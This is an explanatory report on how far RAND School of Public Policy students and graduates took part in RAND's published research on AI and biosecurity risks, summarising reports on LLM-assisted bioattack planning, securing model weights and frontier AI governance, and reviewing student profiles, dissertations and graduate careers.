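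The plans made with a language model were not significantly better than the plans made without one. But 15 teams is a small sample, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to a model. The result also covers only the models of summer 2023, which were far weaker than those Nevo described in July 2026.

None of the three authors appears to be a student or graduate of the school. All three already had doctorates, in aeronautical engineering, political science and social statistics. The school's only doctorate is in policy analysis, so none of them earned a Ph.D. there. Ella Guest was an "AI policy fellow", which probably means she held the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship.

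Students could still have been on the teams. Mouton and colleagues thank, without naming them, 27 researchers from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Some of the researchers had no detailed knowledge of past biological attacks, and none needed a security clearance, so foreign students could have taken part. Each researcher worked at most 80 hours, or ten working days, which would have suited a student's timetable. But even if all 27 RAND researchers had been students, they would have worked at most 2,160 hours in total, about a year of full-time work for one person.

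RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights* the same year. The report examines what an AI company would have to do to stop different kinds of attackers from stealing a model's weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Irregular, a company that one of the report's authors runs, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report matches these methods to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states, and sets out five levels of security.

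The authors found that companies could take most of the urgent steps within about a year. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. No company could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and developing the measures needed to do so might take five years.

We found no students or graduates who worked on this paper. Five of the six authors worked at RAND (Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley), and the sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at the company Pattern Labs. The authors thank 11 people for help with editing, reviewing and strategy.

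One of the 11, Gabriel Kulp, is a Technology and Security Policy Fellow who is working towards a Ph.D. in AI, according to *Gabriel Kulp*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The RAND School has no such degree, so Kulp must be studying somewhere else. Through the fellowship at RAND, Kulp does work that a doctoral student at the school might hope to do, studying how to protect the most sensitive AI data centres and starting to build prototypes of secure computing equipment.

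The school's professors are easier to identify in this report than its students. Alstott is a co-author, and Henry Willis is thanked.

### The reports since 2025

The weights report made recommendations to companies but did not cover how a government might enforce them. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) addressed enforcement in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They studied seven systems that enforce security rules in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

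Mitch and colleagues compared four options. Binding government standards would provide the most security but put the heaviest burden on companies. The government could require good security only from companies that want to sell AI to federal agencies, or the industry could run its own certification scheme. The weakest option was self-regulation with some government help. They didn't recommend one because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects frontier AI to become.

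No students or graduates of the school were found among the report's seven authors. Karen Schwindt was already a RAND policy analyst in 2019, according to speaker biographies from the research company NSI (2019). Gregory Smith is also a policy analyst and has degrees from Columbia and Princeton, according to his contributor page, *Gregory Smith*, on the national security law website Lawfare. Henry Bradley had worked on the weights report. The other four are Ian Mitch, Matthew Malone, Wesley Hurd and James Gimbi. Mitch and colleagues also thank Willis for guidance on the scope and methods.

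In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked which laws and policies would make an AI catastrophe less likely. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and members can revise their answers between rounds. Their panel of 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of measure in January and February 2025.

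The panel was not very hopeful about most of the measures, and by the last round it had grown more doubtful that they were feasible. It preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and it considered mandatory standards and mandatory audits among the least promising. Mitch and colleagues had rated binding standards highest for security, but the panel was also judging feasibility, and it thought broad federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years.

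We found no students or graduates who worked on this research. Sasha Romanosky is very unlikely to have been a student, because he peer-reviewed the governance report.

If the federal government is unlikely to act, others may have to. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, asked what businesses and civil society could do about the risks of transformative AI. They reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and drew on five tabletop exercises that RAND had designed. They concluded that AI companies should manage the technical risks themselves, while large buyers, investors and insurers could reward the safer ones. Employers, unions and charities could help people cope with the changes AI brings. *Students or graduates: none found.*

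The home page of the RAND School of Public Policy lists two more publications. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is a working paper. *Optimizing Data Center Siting* is a tool for choosing where to put data centres, given the limits set by infrastructure, the environment and local communities. The page gives their titles but not their authors, methods or findings, and no student or graduate contributors were found for either. Their appearance on the home page is weak evidence that students took part, because the school may be showing recent RAND work to attract applicants.

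The five main reports have 21 authors. Nine were almost certainly not students when they wrote the reports, because they already had a doctorate in another subject, a senior post, a staff job as an analyst or an employer outside RAND. There is no good evidence either way for the other 12, so "none found" does not mean there were none. Some could have studied at the school, and one or two could even have been students at the time.

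### What six current students have published

Six students have interests close to CAST's work. If students had a large part in its published research, one would expect to see these six names on it.

| Student | Degree | Subjects | Publications on RAND profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briana Lewis | Ph.D. | AI, biosecurity, quantum technology, space systems | None listed |
| Shannon Walsh | Ph.D. | Biotechnology, health policy, national security | Two |
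| Aris Richardson | Ph.D. | Loss of control of advanced AI, competition with China, compute regulation | None listed |
| Gaurav Sett | Ph.D. | Frontier AI and national security | One |
| Zara Abdurahaman | Ph.D. | AI safety, AI evaluations, AI governance | Unknown |
| Jennifer Cheung | M.Phil. | Cybersecurity, emerging technology | One |

None of the six is an author of any of the five main reports, and none is named in the acknowledgments of the reports on biological attacks, model weights and governance. Their absence means little for the two reports from 2024, since some of the six may not have enrolled by then, but it is more informative for the later reports.

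The table lists four publications by three students. It is unclear whether any of the four concerns AI, biosecurity or security, or whether the students led the work or helped others with it. RAND credits Walsh with two, but Walsh's interests include health policy as well as biotechnology, so both could easily be about public health.

It is unclear whether Sett wrote their one publication as a fellow or as a student, because RAND uses a single profile for both periods. If Sett wrote it as a fellow, it should be credited to the fellowship, not the school.

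Cheung has the background closest to the work on model weights. According to RAND's *Jennifer Cheung*, she spent more than a decade in cybersecurity, part of it at a US Navy research centre, and holds a patent on a way to detect data exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system. *Securing AI Model Weights* addresses this kind of theft. There is no evidence that Cheung has worked on the problem at RAND. M.Phil. students have only 21 months to find a suitable project.

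Lewis and Abdurahaman have broader interests. RAND's *Briana Lewis* describes research on how governments assess new technologies and turn them into military capabilities. Lewis's fields include AI, biosecurity and directed energy weapons. Aspen Digital's *Zara Abdurahaman* lists AI safety, AI evaluations and technologies with both civilian and military uses as subjects of Abdurahaman's past work. But the page exists because Abdurahaman belongs to a working group on AI and food security, which has little to do with protecting frontier models. Richardson's work on loss of control is much closer to CAST's, though RAND lists no publications on it.

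### Dissertations

Dissertations are the only research certain to be a student's work. RAND publishes them in a separate series, and a committee of the school's faculty must approve each one.

The clearest example on AI since 2024 is the dissertation *The Potential for Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Funding Research* (2024). It examines how research funding agencies could use AI when deciding which proposals to support, and whether this would make their decisions more efficient, transparent and objective. Steven Popper chaired the committee, Osonde Osoba and Luke Matthews were the other members, and Jonathan Grant was the outside reader. The dissertation treats AI as a tool for administrators and has little to do with keeping models secure or preventing their misuse.

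No dissertation from 2024 or later on biosecurity or the security of frontier models has turned up, though the school awarded 20 doctorates in 2024 alone. A student who started a Ph.D. after RAND's AI programme began to grow in 2022 may only be finishing now, so the next two or three years will be a better test of whether students choose these subjects.

An older dissertation did affect RAND's AI research. In 2020 Elizabeth Bartels completed *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* at what was then the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Her dissertation argued for a more social scientific approach to the games that analysts use to think through conflicts. Mouton and colleagues cite it to defend their own method. Some critics wanted a standard, repeatable test, but Mouton and colleagues thought real attackers were too inventive for that, so they let their teams improvise and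 then measured the results.

Bartels is not among the people they thank, but in 2022 Bartels edited a RAND report with Aaron Frank, who later helped review the study of biological attacks. So a graduate's ideas reached this research, though there is no sign that Bartels worked on it.

### Where graduates went

The school's graduates are even harder to trace than its students. We found no clear case of a graduate joining RAND's AI or biosecurity staff after finishing their degree.

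CAST's leaders are the easiest people to check. RAND gives their job titles but not their degrees. Five of the eight direct research or the centre as a whole, and the other three run operations. Dozens of people work under them, and some may well be graduates of the school, but RAND does not list their education in one place.

There is also no clear case of a graduate who took this kind of work to government or an AI company. Some TASP alumni did so, but RAND did not say that any of them had studied at the school. They could all have been fellows or ordinary staff.

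Some students already have ties to other institutes. IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank, lists Sett as a non-resident fellow, and Abdurahaman is connected to Aspen Digital through the working group. Both are still students, so it is too early to count them as graduates who took their expertise elsewhere.

### Why students may be missing from the record

Students hold a RAND job title while they work on projects, so a report that gives an author's affiliation as "RAND" does not show whether that author is a student or a permanent researcher. *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies five of its authors this way.

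Many people who help with a study aren't listed as authors. An assistant policy researcher might spend a few weeks on interviews or a literature review and get a line in the acknowledgments, or nothing. The biological attacks study, for example, involved 27 RAND researchers it doesn't name. Students could therefore have assisted with these studies without being listed as authors, but RAND would normally have listed them if they had designed the studies or written large parts of them.

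Some research never becomes public, because government clients can keep a report private and work that uses classified information may stay secret for decades. Students with a security clearance could have done a good deal of work on how foreign states attack computer systems that has no public record. Students without a clearance could not have done such work, so the unpublished research probably includes more by permanent staff than by students.

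When a student graduates and takes a job at RAND, the new title replaces the old one in their biography, so a report they wrote as a student the year before looks like the work of a staff researcher. Profiles on other organisations' websites can be years out of date. MATS still uses the old name for Kulp's fellowship.
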